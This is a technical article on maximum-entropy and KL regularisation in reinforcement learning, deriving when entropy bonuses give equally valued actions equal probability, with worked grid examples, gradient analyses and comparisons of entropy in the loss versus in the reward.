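# Maximum-entropy regularisation in reinforcement learning and how evenly equally good actions are chosen

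## Background: policies, action values and the entropy term

Maximum-entropy regularisation is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the program's choices are, to the usual goal of high reward. Training therefore favours programs that spread their choices over several actions instead of settling on one. Spreading the choice between two actions that lead to equally good results doesn't reduce the reward. Whether the bonus divides the probability equally between them, as researchers often say it does, depends on what counts as equally good and on where the bonus appears in the training objective.

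### Tied actions in a small grid

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard set-up. An agent, the program that learns, interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step it receives a state, a description of its current situation, and takes an action. The environment then supplies a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The return is the total reward from a given step onwards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, at most 1, for every step of delay. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

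An agent moves on a three-by-three grid with a wall in the centre cell. It starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in the middle of the top row. Every open cell has exactly two open neighbours, so the agent always has two possible moves. Each move earns a reward of −1, the episode ends at the goal, and there is no discounting. The agent can go round the wall by the left (left, up, up, right) or by the right (right, up, up, left), and both routes take four moves. If the agent takes the shortest route after its first move, Q(start, left) and Q(start, right) are both −4. Actions with the same action value in the same state are called tied.

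Now let the agent go left with probability p. Its expected return is p × (−4) + (1 − p) × (−4), which is −4 for every p, so an objective based on reward alone gives no reason to prefer one value of p over another. Maximising reward alone never requires randomness either. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) note in their tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that in a problem of this kind, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state. A training run may end on any of the many optimal policies, depending on the starting weights, the random samples and how the code breaks ties.

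An action's Q value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. If the agent tended to waste steps on the left side of the wall, Q(start, left) would fall below −4 and the tie would disappear, even with the same map.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the available actions and an action with probability zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always goes left, with probabilities (1, 0), has entropy 0. At (0.9, 0.1) the entropy is 0.325 nats, and at (0.5, 0.5) it is log 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two options allow. The curve is steep near certainty and flat near the middle: moving from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) gains 0.325 nats, while moving from (0.6, 0.4) to an even split gains only 0.020. An entropy bonus therefore pushes hard against total certainty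 and only weakly against a mild lean to one side.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log (π(a) / π₀(a)).

The KL divergence is zero when π and π₀ match and positive otherwise. In reinforcement learning, π₀ is often a fixed reference policy, and training penalises the agent for moving away from it. If the reference is uniform, so that π₀(a) = 1/n for each of n actions, then KL(π ‖ π₀) = log n − H(π). Subtracting α KL(π ‖ π₀) from the reward is therefore the same as adding αH(π) and subtracting α log n, which does not depend on the policy. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use this to treat the ordinary entropy bonus as a special case of a KL penalty.

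The table applies both to the first move in the grid, with α = 0.5 and the shortest way afterwards.

| Probability of left, right | Expected return | Entropy | KL from uniform | Return + 0.5 × entropy | Return − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.693 | −4.000 | −4.347 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | −4 | 0.325 | 0.368 | −3.837 | −4.184 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −4 | 0.693 | 0 | −3.653 | −4.000 |

The last two columns differ by 0.347 in every row, and both are highest at the even split. A reference policy that gave the left action more probability would shift that peak toward the left action, even though the two actions have equal value.

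The weight α is the temperature. Its size means little on its own, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature by ten. Total entropy is a poor guide to how evenly a policy treats ties. In a state with four actions, where the first two are tied for best and the other two are bad, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) split the tie evenly and have an entropy of 0.693 nats. The probabilities (0.8, 0.067, 0.067, 0.067) have a higher entropy, 0.720 nats, even though they favour one tied action over the other by twelve to one.

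### One term, two objectives

Algorithms add the entropy term in two different places. The first is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The loss for a common version of it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is

loss = policy loss + c₁ × value loss − c₂ × average entropy at the sampled states.

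The policy loss falls as actions that did better than expected become more likely. The value loss trains an estimate of the return expected from each state. The third term, the entropy bonus, lowers the loss when the policy is more random. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the same formula with the signs reversed. They made the entropy bonus optional and left it out of their own runs on seven simulated robotics tasks, so a run described as PPO may not have used one.

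A3C, the parallel training method of Mnih and colleagues, follows the same pattern. Its update to the policy has the direction

∇ log π(a|s) × (R − V(s)) + β ∇H(π(·|s)),

where R is the return, V(s) is the estimated value of the state and β is the weight on entropy. R contains nothing but reward from the environment. The entropy part makes the policy more random in the states the agent happens to visit, and no credit for randomness passes back to the earlier decisions that led there.

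The second place is the reward itself. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, maximise

J(π) = Σ E[ r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)) ],

summed over all time steps, with the expectation taken over the states and actions that the policy itself produces. Here an early action earns credit for the randomness it makes possible later. The value of a state becomes a soft value, expected future reward plus temperature-weighted future entropy.

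The two objectives are the same for a single decision but can differ as soon as a second decision follows. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020) derives the policy update for the second objective. It has the same form as the usual update with an entropy bonus, except that its value estimates include future entropy. Two actions that tie on reward alone can therefore differ in soft value if one of them leads to states with more choices.

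Counting entropy as reward can also favour longer episodes, since every extra step adds another bonus. In the grid, each move has a reward of −1, and choosing it by a fair coin adds an entropy bonus of α log 2. Once α exceeds about 1.44, the bonus outweighs the −1, and a long random walk scores higher than a short one. A KL penalty towards the uniform policy never has this effect, because it never adds to the reward. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty differ by a constant that doesn't affect a single decision but accumulates over steps, so they are fully interchangeable only when the number of steps and the number of actions per state are fixed.

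A small rise in temperature can sharply change how agents behave. In a 2025 experiment, reported in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, Choe and Kim trained agents to cross an empty grid room in as few moves as possible, the minimum being 10. When they added the entropy bonus directly to PPO's reward, the agents averaged 10.03 moves at a temperature of 0.002 and acted almost deterministically. At higher temperatures the agents wandered, averaging 148 moves at 0.003 and 206 at 0.004. When Choe and Kim instead estimated future entropy separately and discounted it more steeply, the averages stayed between 10.07 and 11.84 at the same three temperatures, and the agents took more varied routes than the near-deterministic ones had. This is one small task, but it is a shortest-path task much like the grid above. The failure occurred over a narrow range of temperatures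 and came from the way the entropy reward was handled.

Crediting one form with results obtained from the other would therefore be a mistake. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) examined which part of soft actor-critic accounts for its results by keeping entropy in the step that improves the policy and removing it from the step that computes values. Without this entropy reward, performance and robustness were comparable or better.

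### Where the term came from

The two forms have separate origins. Adding entropy to the loss goes back to early work on policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy's parameters to raise the expected return. Mnih and colleagues credit the idea to Ronald Williams and Jing Peng in 1991, who found it particularly helpful on tasks requiring hierarchical behaviour.

Entropy over whole courses of action came from a different problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving to infer what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh cared about. Many different distributions over routes fit the same records, so they applied the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that matches the data and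 adds no further preference. They used entropy to resolve this ambiguity, not to encourage exploration. Under the resulting model, routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example of a tie in which three equally good paths lead from A to B. At the first fork, one branch is the whole of path 3, while the other divides again into paths 1 and 2. A model that splits evenly at each fork gives path 3 half the probability and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives every path a third, so at the first fork it gives one third to path 3 and two thirds to the other branch. No policy on this map can make all three paths equally likely and also split evenly at each fork.

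Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) presented soft Q-learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. The algorithm extended the entropy-in-reward objective to neural networks and continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. They contrasted it with methods that "greedily maximize entropy at the current time step" and do not seek out states where more randomness will be possible. Soft actor-critic followed in 2018 with a more stable training procedure. The paper that introduced it states that where several actions seem equally attractive, "the policy will commit equal probability mass to those actions," a claim that many later papers repeat.

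That sentence describes the ideal solution of the objective, and "equally attractive" must mean equal in soft value. The practical algorithm is more limited because it commonly uses a Gaussian policy, a bell curve with a single peak. If steering hard left and steering hard right both avoid an obstacle, a single bell curve cannot make both likely without making the actions between them, which cause a collision, even more likely.

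By 2026 the use of the entropy term had spread well beyond robots and games. Taricco's review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes language models, where each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training can quickly reduce these models' entropy and leave a narrow set of responses. Taricco mainly warns that entropy over actions, entropy over whole trajectories and entropy over tokens are separate quantities, and that more of any one of them is not always better.

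### Why researchers add it

The most common reason for adding an entropy term is to encourage exploration. An agent that settles early on one mediocre action stops gathering evidence about the others. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues included an entropy bonus in PPO to ensure sufficient exploration, and Mnih and colleagues reported that an entropy term discouraged early convergence to poor deterministic policies.

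A related reason is that randomness can make optimisation easier. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) made random changes to the policy's parameters to map the surface that training climbs. They found policy optimisation hard even with exact gradients, so noisy samples are only part of the difficulty. In some of the environments they tried, but not all, more random policies smoothed the surface, connected separate local peaks and allowed larger learning rates. The evidence for these effects is qualitative.

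Theorists value the entropy term because it singles out one solution. With reward alone, every mixture of left and right in the grid is optimal. Chi and colleagues explain that adding an entropy term to the reward adds curvature and leaves exactly one optimal policy, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(soft action value / temperature). This policy loses at most α log n / (1 − γ) in ordinary value. With n = 2 actions, a temperature of α = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.69, while returns can reach 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Finding the optimal policy is still not simple, because the objective is not concave unless the temperature is unreasonably large.

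Robustness is the reason with the most riding on ties. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues argued that an agent able to do a task in several ways has more options when something disturbs it. Suppose that a fault closes the left route in the grid and that the agent cannot turn back. A policy that always goes left then fails every time, and an evenly split policy fails half the time. (A policy that always goes right never fails, but nobody knew in advance which side would close.)

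Exploration and smoother optimisation are benefits during training, and an agent could gain them even if its finished policy always chose the same one of several equally good actions. A higher score with the entropy term therefore does not show that even choice produced the improvement. The case for even choice in a finished policy depends first on whether the entropy term gives tied actions equal probability. If it does, the case also depends on whether the even split protects the agent when rewards or surroundings change, and whether it helps in states the agent never encountered in training.

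## Theory for a single decision: why tied actions receive equal probability

When an agent makes only one decision, the best policy under an entropy bonus gives tied actions exactly equal probability. The proof assumes that the bonus treats every action label alike and that the policy can represent any probability distribution over the actions. The result describes the optimum, which a training run may not reach.

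### The softmax policy

Take one state with n actions and fixed action values q₁, …, qₙ. No decision follows, so q_a is just the expected reward of action a. (With later decisions, q_a would have to include future entropy.) The task is to find the probabilities π_a, adding up to 1, that maximise

F(π) = Σ π_a q_a − α Σ π_a log π_a,

which is expected value plus α times entropy. A small increase in π_a changes F at the rate q_a − α(log π_a + 1). At the best policy this rate must be the same for every action. If it were not, moving a little probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate would raise F. Call the common rate c. Then

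log π_a = q_a/α − (1 + c/α).

The bracket is the same for all actions, so π_a is proportional to exp(q_a/α). Dividing by the total gives the softmax policy:

π*_a = exp(q_a/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(q_b/α).

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state the same solution and its score, α log Z.

At any positive temperature α, the best policy gives every action some probability. The slope of −p log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability to an unused action always gains more from entropy than it loses in reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) includes a contrary theorem, which states that below some positive temperature the best policy gives wrong answers zero probability. Its proof bounds the entropy gained by a constant times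 the probability moved, but that bound fails near zero. By the softmax formula, a wrong answer with reward 0 has exp(−1/α) times the probability of a correct answer with reward 1, which is about 0.00005 times at α = 0.1. The paper is right that correct answers receive equal probability, but wrong answers reach zero probability only in the limit as α goes to 0.

The softmax policy is also the only optimum. The function −p log p curves downwards everywhere (its second derivative is −1/p), which makes F strictly concave: halfway between two different policies, F is higher than the average of its values at the two. If two different policies were both best, the one halfway between them would beat both. Substituting q_a = α log π*_a + α log Z into F shows how much any other policy loses:

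F(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*).

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove uniqueness for continuous states and actions as well.

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels Z:

π*_a / π*_b = exp((q_a − q_b)/α).

If the two actions tie, the ratio is exp(0) = 1 at every temperature, whatever other actions are available.

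Tied actions receive equal probability under any strictly concave bonus that ignores action labels, so the logarithm isn't essential. Swapping the probabilities of two tied actions leaves F unchanged, so doing this to the best policy must give another best policy. Strict concavity allows only one best policy, so the two probabilities must already be equal. One such bonus is Tsallis entropy, an alternative to Shannon entropy that Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) discuss in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*.

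### Near-ties and the scale of reward

Suppose three actions have values 1, 1 and 0.9.

| Temperature α | Each tied action | Third action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.969 |
| 0.1 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.984 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.00002 | 1.000 |

The tied actions have equal probability in every row. But at α = 1 the worse third action is nearly as probable, so an even spread at high temperature is poor evidence that actions are tied. As α falls towards zero, the policy approaches an even choice among only the best actions.

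Exact ties are rare once a program estimates values from data. Suppose two actions are both worth 1 but are estimated at 1.00 and 0.99. At temperature α = 0.1, the probabilities split 52.5 to 47.5. At α = 0.01 the split is 73 to 27, and at α = 0.001 it is about 22,000 to 1. A low temperature makes bad actions rare, but it also magnifies small errors between good ones. A useful temperature must be well above the estimation errors and well below the real differences in value, and some problems have no such temperature. Jhaveri and colleagues show that the errors can shift the probability of any set of actions by at most the square root of (largest value error / temperature). If the largest error is a hundredth of the temperature, the shift is at most 0.1.

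Rescaling the rewards acts like changing the temperature α. Exactly tied actions still receive equal probability, but a program that rescales rewards during training changes the split between nearly equal actions even if α is constant.

The number of actions also affects how often the agent chooses the best ones. If there are ten actions worth 0.9 instead of one, still at α = 0.1, the combined probability of the two best actions falls from 84% to 35%, though they remain equally likely. Mohammadpour and colleagues attribute this to the range of the entropy term, 0 to log n, which grows with the number of actions n. They propose dividing the temperature by log n. In this example, that reduces the combined probability of the ten inferior actions from 65% to 29%.

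They also found that soft actor-critic's automatic temperature can rise without limit. The temperature rises whenever entropy is below a target, usually −1 for each dimension of the action (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative). If a one-dimensional action can only lie between −0.005 and 0.005, its entropy cannot exceed log 0.01, or about −4.6 nats. The policy can never reach the target, so the temperature keeps rising and differences in value stop affecting which action is chosen. Expressing the same action in larger numbers would avoid this.

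### How training moves two tied actions

Training approaches the optimum gradually, and without an entropy term it doesn't head for an even split. A softmax policy stores a score, or logit, θ_a for each action and sets π_a = exp(θ_a) / Σ exp(θ_b). Raising θ_a raises π_a at the rate π_a(1 − π_a) and lowers every other π_b at the rate π_a π_b. Expected value therefore changes at the rate

π_a (q_a − q̄),

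where q̄ is the policy's average value. The bracket is the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, build their analysis on this gradient.

Each action's logit moves in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Tied actions have the same advantage, so the more probable one gets the larger update. With probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and values (1, 1, 0.9), the tied actions both have an advantage of 0.03 and the third has −0.07. The logits then move in proportion to 0.012, 0.009 and −0.021, which widens the gap between the tied actions. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that each exact update multiplies the ratio of the tied probabilities by exp(η × advantage × (π₁ − π₂)), where η is the step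 size. In the limit, one of the two tied actions has probability 1.

Training approaches that limit slowly, however. If it follows the exact gradient in very small steps from the same start, the tied actions have probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.28 when the third action's probability has fallen to 0.01, and 0.85 and 0.15 when it has fallen to 0.001. Stopping at either point gives a policy with almost the full value, but its split between the tied actions depends on where training started and when it stopped. If the two actions had started with equal probabilities, they would have stayed equal.

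Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same feedback for final outcomes and conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable. That conclusion is too strong for ties, because if every available outcome ties, all advantages are zero and the exact gradient leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged. They also write that the result holds regardless of entropy bonuses, "as long as the objective remains expected return", but an entropy bonus changes the objective.

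With the entropy bonus, the gradient has the same form, except that q_a − α log π_a replaces q_a in both the action's value and the average. The added term, −α log π_a, is larger for rarer actions. From the same start at α = 0.1, the logit of the more probable tied action now rises by 0.005 and that of the less probable one by 0.012, so the less probable one catches up. At a lower temperature, α = 0.02, the more probable one still gains slightly more at first (0.0106 against 0.0097). The less probable one gains more later, once the third action has lost enough probability that the more probable one's advantage is small.

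Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that the gap between the logits of tied actions shrinks to zero. They track the mismatch αθ_a − q_a for each action, minus its average over all actions. At the softmax optimum every mismatch is zero. If αη is no more than 1, each exact update multiplies the overall size of the mismatches by at most 1 − αη × (smallest action probability), and they show that the smallest probability does not approach zero. For two tied actions the q terms cancel, so their mismatches differ by α times the gap between their logits, and the gap shrinks to zero as the mismatches do.

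The pull toward equal probability is weaker at low temperature. Close to the optimum, each update shrinks the logit gap between two tied actions by a fraction equal to αη times the probability of either action. With η = 0.4 and the same three values, the gap halves in about 40 updates at α = 0.1 but takes about 350 at α = 0.01. A schedule that cuts the temperature quickly can therefore preserve an imbalance from early training.

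### What sampling changes

Exact gradients require knowing every action's value. In practice, the agent samples an action a, sees a reward R and updates from that. In the basic algorithm that Mei, Zhong and colleagues study, the sampled action's logit rises by η(1 − π_a)R and the logit of every other action b falls by ηπ_b R. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that these changes always sum to zero.

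If two actions both give a reward of 1 and start with equal probability, a single draw with η = 0.1 moves their probabilities to 0.525 and 0.475. The sampled action is now more likely to be drawn again, but each further draw of it moves the logits less. These two effects cancel on average, so the probabilities wander at random and nothing brings them back to even. Subtracting the average reward from R would stop the wandering here, because every update would then be zero. With a worse third action present, the updates resume, and besides being noisy, they favour the more probable of the two tied actions on average.

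Larger batches reduce the noise but do not eliminate it. If a policy gives two correct answers equal probability, a batch of eight correct answers contains four of each only 27% of the time. Lochab and colleagues tested the effect of this noise on a softmax policy over a small set of outputs, three of them correct. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation, which scores each sampled answer against the average of its batch. Even from a uniform start, the policy collapsed onto one correct output, and chance determined which one.

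With an entropy bonus, noise still disturbs the probabilities of tied actions, but the bonus adds a pull back towards equality that is otherwise missing. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) proves that sampled softmax updates with an entropy bonus reach the neighbourhood of the best policy with high probability. A long enough run should therefore give tied actions nearly, but not exactly, equal probabilities.

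The analysis so far assumes a separate logit for each action in each state. Neural networks share parameters across states, so an update in one state moves the logits in others. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) study a harmful case in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. An action such as descending a staircase is useless in most states, so training lowers its logit there, which also lowers it in the one state where the agent needs the action. They prove that an entropy bonus keeps the action's probability above a floor of exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight on entropy. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, that floor is exp(−10,000), which is too small to protect the action in practice. Two actions that tie in one state can likewise end up with different probabilities there because one of them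 does badly elsewhere.

### Reference policies that favour one action

With both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty of weight λ towards a reference policy π₀, the objective is

Σ π_a q_a + αH(π) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

Expanding the KL term and collecting the logarithms gives

Σ π_a (q_a + λ log π₀_a) − (α + λ) Σ π_a log π_a.

This is the original problem with temperature α + λ and with λ log π₀_a added to each value. The softmax formula therefore applies directly:

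π*_a ∝ π₀_a^(λ/(α+λ)) × exp(q_a/(α + λ)).

Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, derive the same solution for continuous actions. For two tied actions the exponential cancels, leaving

π*₁ / π*₂ = (π₀₁ / π₀₂)^(λ/(α+λ)).

Suppose the reference favours the left of two tied actions by 0.8 to 0.2.

| Entropy weight α | Exponent on the reference ratio | Left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80, 0.20 |
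| λ | 1/2 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 3λ | 1/4 | 0.59, 0.41 |
| 9λ | 1/10 | 0.53, 0.47 |

With the KL penalty alone, tied actions keep the reference's proportions exactly. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its probability under the original model. Language models start with uneven proportions, so they tend to keep them. Adding an entropy bonus makes the split more even, but never fully even while λ is positive. The bonus also raises the total temperature, so making good actions more equal gives more probability to bad ones.

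The reference policy π₀ still influences the choice among the best actions as the temperature λ goes to zero. Jhaveri and colleagues define an "optimality-filtered" reference, which removes the inferior actions from π₀ and rescales the remaining probabilities. In a single decision with finitely many actions, the KL-penalised policy converges to this filtered reference as λ goes to zero, provided π₀ gives every action some probability. The best actions therefore keep their relative probabilities from π₀, so they are equally likely if π₀ is uniform. An action with zero probability under π₀ has zero probability at any temperature.

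An initial imbalance between tied actions can fade if the reference changes during training. In *FERPO* the reference is the policy that collected the latest batch of data, so each round starts from the result of the last. With α = λ, a 4 to 1 ratio between the probabilities of two tied actions becomes 2 to 1 after one exact round, then 1.41 to 1, then 1.19 to 1. Sanokowski and colleagues prove that, with fixed values and temperature and a positive α, repeating exact updates leads to the ordinary softmax policy, and λ affects only the speed of convergence. Without an entropy bonus, the exponent is 1 and the imbalance never fades.

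### Two labels for one effect

The entropy of a policy's actions depends only on their probabilities, not on what the actions do. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. Maximising action entropy gives each action a probability of one third, so the agent reaches that state two-thirds of the time and the other state only one-third.

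In the softmax formula, an effect with value q and k labels has weight k × exp(q/α), so the distortion is the same as giving the effect one label and raising its value by α log k. At α = 0.1, a second label adds the equivalent of 0.069 to the value. If an effect with value 0.95 has two labels and another with value 1 has one, the worse effect gets 55% of the probability. The extra label gives no protection against faults, because any fault that blocks the effect blocks both labels.

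Baram and colleagues propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead. When each action has a fixed result, the bonus for action a changes from −log π(a) to

−log(π(a) + probability of the other actions with the same next state).

Under the uniform policy in their example, each duplicate action now earns a bonus of 0.405 and the third action earns 1.099, so training shifts probability to the third action until the two next states are equally likely. This is the only optimal distribution over next states, but the duplicates can now divide their half of the probability in any way. For example, the policies (¼, ¼, ½) and (½, 0, ½) score the same.

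To apply the correction, an algorithm must identify duplicate actions. Baram and colleagues train a model to predict, from two consecutive states, which action came between them. In the deterministic case, two actions are duplicates if the model gives both positive probability for the same pair of states. This avoids predicting the next state. When actions have random results, next-state entropy splits into the environment's randomness and a redundancy part, which is larger when an action's results differ from the policy's average results. Baram and colleagues optimise only the redundancy part, since an agent that controls a process has no reason to seek out noise.

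They tested this in a four-room grid with several copies of the action "right", where the agent starts at the bottom right and the goal is at the top left. With ten copies of "right" and one action for each other direction, a uniform policy would move right, away from the goal, ten times in thirteen. They report that reducing redundancy helped in the grid and on standard benchmarks from Atari games and simulated robotics. However, the remedy compares only the next state, so two actions that lead to trivially different next states count as fully distinct, even if nothing that matters depends on the difference.

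### Policies with a single peak

The softmax derivation lets every probability vary freely. A Gaussian policy has only a centre and a width to adjust, so it cannot split its probability between hard left and hard right in the earlier steering example. Suppose the ideal softmax policy there has two narrow peaks of equal weight at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

A policy π falls short of the maximum-entropy optimum by α KL(π ‖ π*), so training a Gaussian policy means minimising KL(π ‖ π*), known as the reverse KL. This measure is large when a policy puts probability where the ideal policy π* has almost none. The best Gaussian therefore covers one peak of π* and leaves out the other, which puts it only α log 2 below the optimum. The start of training determines which peak it covers, just as it determines which of two tied actions is chosen when there is no entropy term.

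Sanokowski and colleagues minimise KL(π* ‖ π), the forward KL, because it encourages a policy to cover every good region. A single Gaussian can do so only by covering the gap as well. In the steering problem, the forward fit has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. It puts 19% of its probability within 0.2 of a good action and 57% between the two good regions. Committing to one side is clearly better. (Many algorithms pass the Gaussian through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. A wide Gaussian can then pile up at both ends, which helps only if the good actions happen to be there.)

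A more flexible policy, such as a mixture of several Gaussians, could represent both peaks, but even the exact softmax solution may not divide probability evenly between them. For continuous actions, softmax gives equal probability density to actions of equal value, so the total probability near a peak also depends on the peak's width. If two actions are equally good but small errors around one of them reduce the value a quarter as much, that peak is twice as wide and receives about twice the probability at any low temperature.

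## Theory for sequences of decisions: how later choices unbalance tied actions

When more decisions follow, an entropy bonus in the reward can give very unequal probabilities to actions with equal expected reward. The agent favours actions that lead to states with many good options, and lowering the temperature doesn't remove this preference. An entropy bonus in the loss doesn't favour actions for the options that follow them, but it can still unbalance tied actions at moderate temperatures, because later random mistakes may reduce reward more after one action than after another.

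### The soft Bellman equation

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. To derive the soft version, let V(s) be the best total an agent can collect from state s onwards, counting both rewards and entropy bonuses. Taking action a in state s is then worth the soft action value

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. This includes every later entropy bonus but not the bonus for the current choice. In state s the agent therefore has to maximise

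Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)).

This is the single-decision problem again, with soft action values in place of fixed ones. Its best score is

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

and the softmax policy π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α) achieves it.

If the task always ends, one can solve these equations backwards from the last decision. If the agent can return to earlier states, V appears on both sides. Repeated substitution still converges when γ is below 1, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is best from every starting distribution. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, give the same softmax form for continuous states and actions. They also prove that exact policy-gradient training approaches this policy exponentially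 fast at a fixed temperature. Their proof covers policies built from a fixed set of features, if the features satisfy certain conditions and can represent the soft action values.

Actions with equal soft values still have equal probabilities. But if a state offers n actions that each have soft value q, the state's soft value is q + α log n, and the extra α log n raises the soft value of every action that leads there.

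### Counting paths

Suppose an agent first chooses left or right. Left ends the episode with a return of 1. Right leads to a second state with four actions, each of which also ends the episode with a return of 1. There is no discounting.

The soft value of the second state is 1 + α log 4, so right is worth 1 + α log 4 and left is worth 1. The ratio of their probabilities is

exp(α log 4 / α) = 4.

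The temperature cancels, so the agent goes right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2 at every temperature, even though all its choices lead to the same return. After going right, it chooses each of the four later actions with equal probability, so each of the five complete paths has probability 1/5.

The same rule holds in any undiscounted problem where actions have fixed results. Multiplying the policy's probabilities along a path cancels all the intermediate soft values and leaves

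probability of path = exp((return − V(start))/α).

Paths with equal returns are therefore equally likely, as in the route model of Ziebart and colleagues. At a fork, the probability of taking each branch is proportional to the number of good paths through it.

Path counts can grow quickly. Suppose an agent chooses between a corridor of twenty moves and an open room that it crosses with ten moves to the right and ten up, in any order. The corridor has one shortest path, while the room has 184,756. At low temperature the agent enters the corridor only about once in 185,000 attempts, even though both routes take equally long. In the three-by-three grid, by contrast, the left and right routes are mirror images, so their soft values are equal and the split remains even.

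Discounting weakens the effect. With γ = 0.9 and the later rewards raised so that left and right still tie, the ratio in the first example falls from 4 to 4^0.9, or 3.48, and right has probability 0.78. Random transitions also change the rule, because the agent averages soft values instead of counting paths. If right led to the four-action state only half the time, and otherwise ended the episode immediately with a return of 1, its advantage would be half of α log 4, making right twice as likely as left.

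### When later choices include mistakes

With entropy in the loss and separate logits for each state, training comes to rest when

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q^π(s, a)/α),

where Q^π is the ordinary action value under the agent's own policy, counting reward alone. In the example, left and right both have an ordinary action value of 1, so each has probability 0.5. Left now accounts for half of all episodes, and each path on the right for one-eighth.

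Now change the example so that three of the four later actions return 0 and only one returns 1. Left and right still tie for an agent that acts perfectly afterwards, but this agent doesn't. At α = 0.2 it chooses the good later action with probability

exp(5) / (exp(5) + 3) = 0.980.

Right is therefore worth 0.980 and left is worth 1. Dividing the difference by 0.2 and applying the softmax gives left a probability of 0.525. The two actions are no longer tied because randomness in the agent's later choices reduces its reward only after it goes right.

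Adding entropy to the reward has the opposite effect. The second state now has a soft value of 0.2 × log(exp(5) + 3), or 1.004, because the entropy bonus slightly exceeds the reward lost to mistakes. The agent therefore chooses right with probability 0.505.

Including a KL penalty towards the uniform policy in the reward gives a third result, because the number of actions varies from state to state. When all four later actions are good, choosing evenly among them incurs no penalty, and left and right remain equally likely. When only one is good, choosing it almost every time incurs a penalty of nearly α log 4, so the agent avoids the right branch.

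| Method | Probability of right, four good later actions, any α | One good later action, α = 0.2 | One good later action, α near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the reward | 0.800 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Entropy in the loss | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.500 |
| KL penalty from uniform in the reward | 0.500 | 0.203 | 0.200 |

An entropy bonus in the reward favours branches with more good continuations, while the KL penalty favours branches where a larger share of continuations are good. That share is the chance that a random walk from the branch would succeed. A result about one method therefore may not hold for the other.

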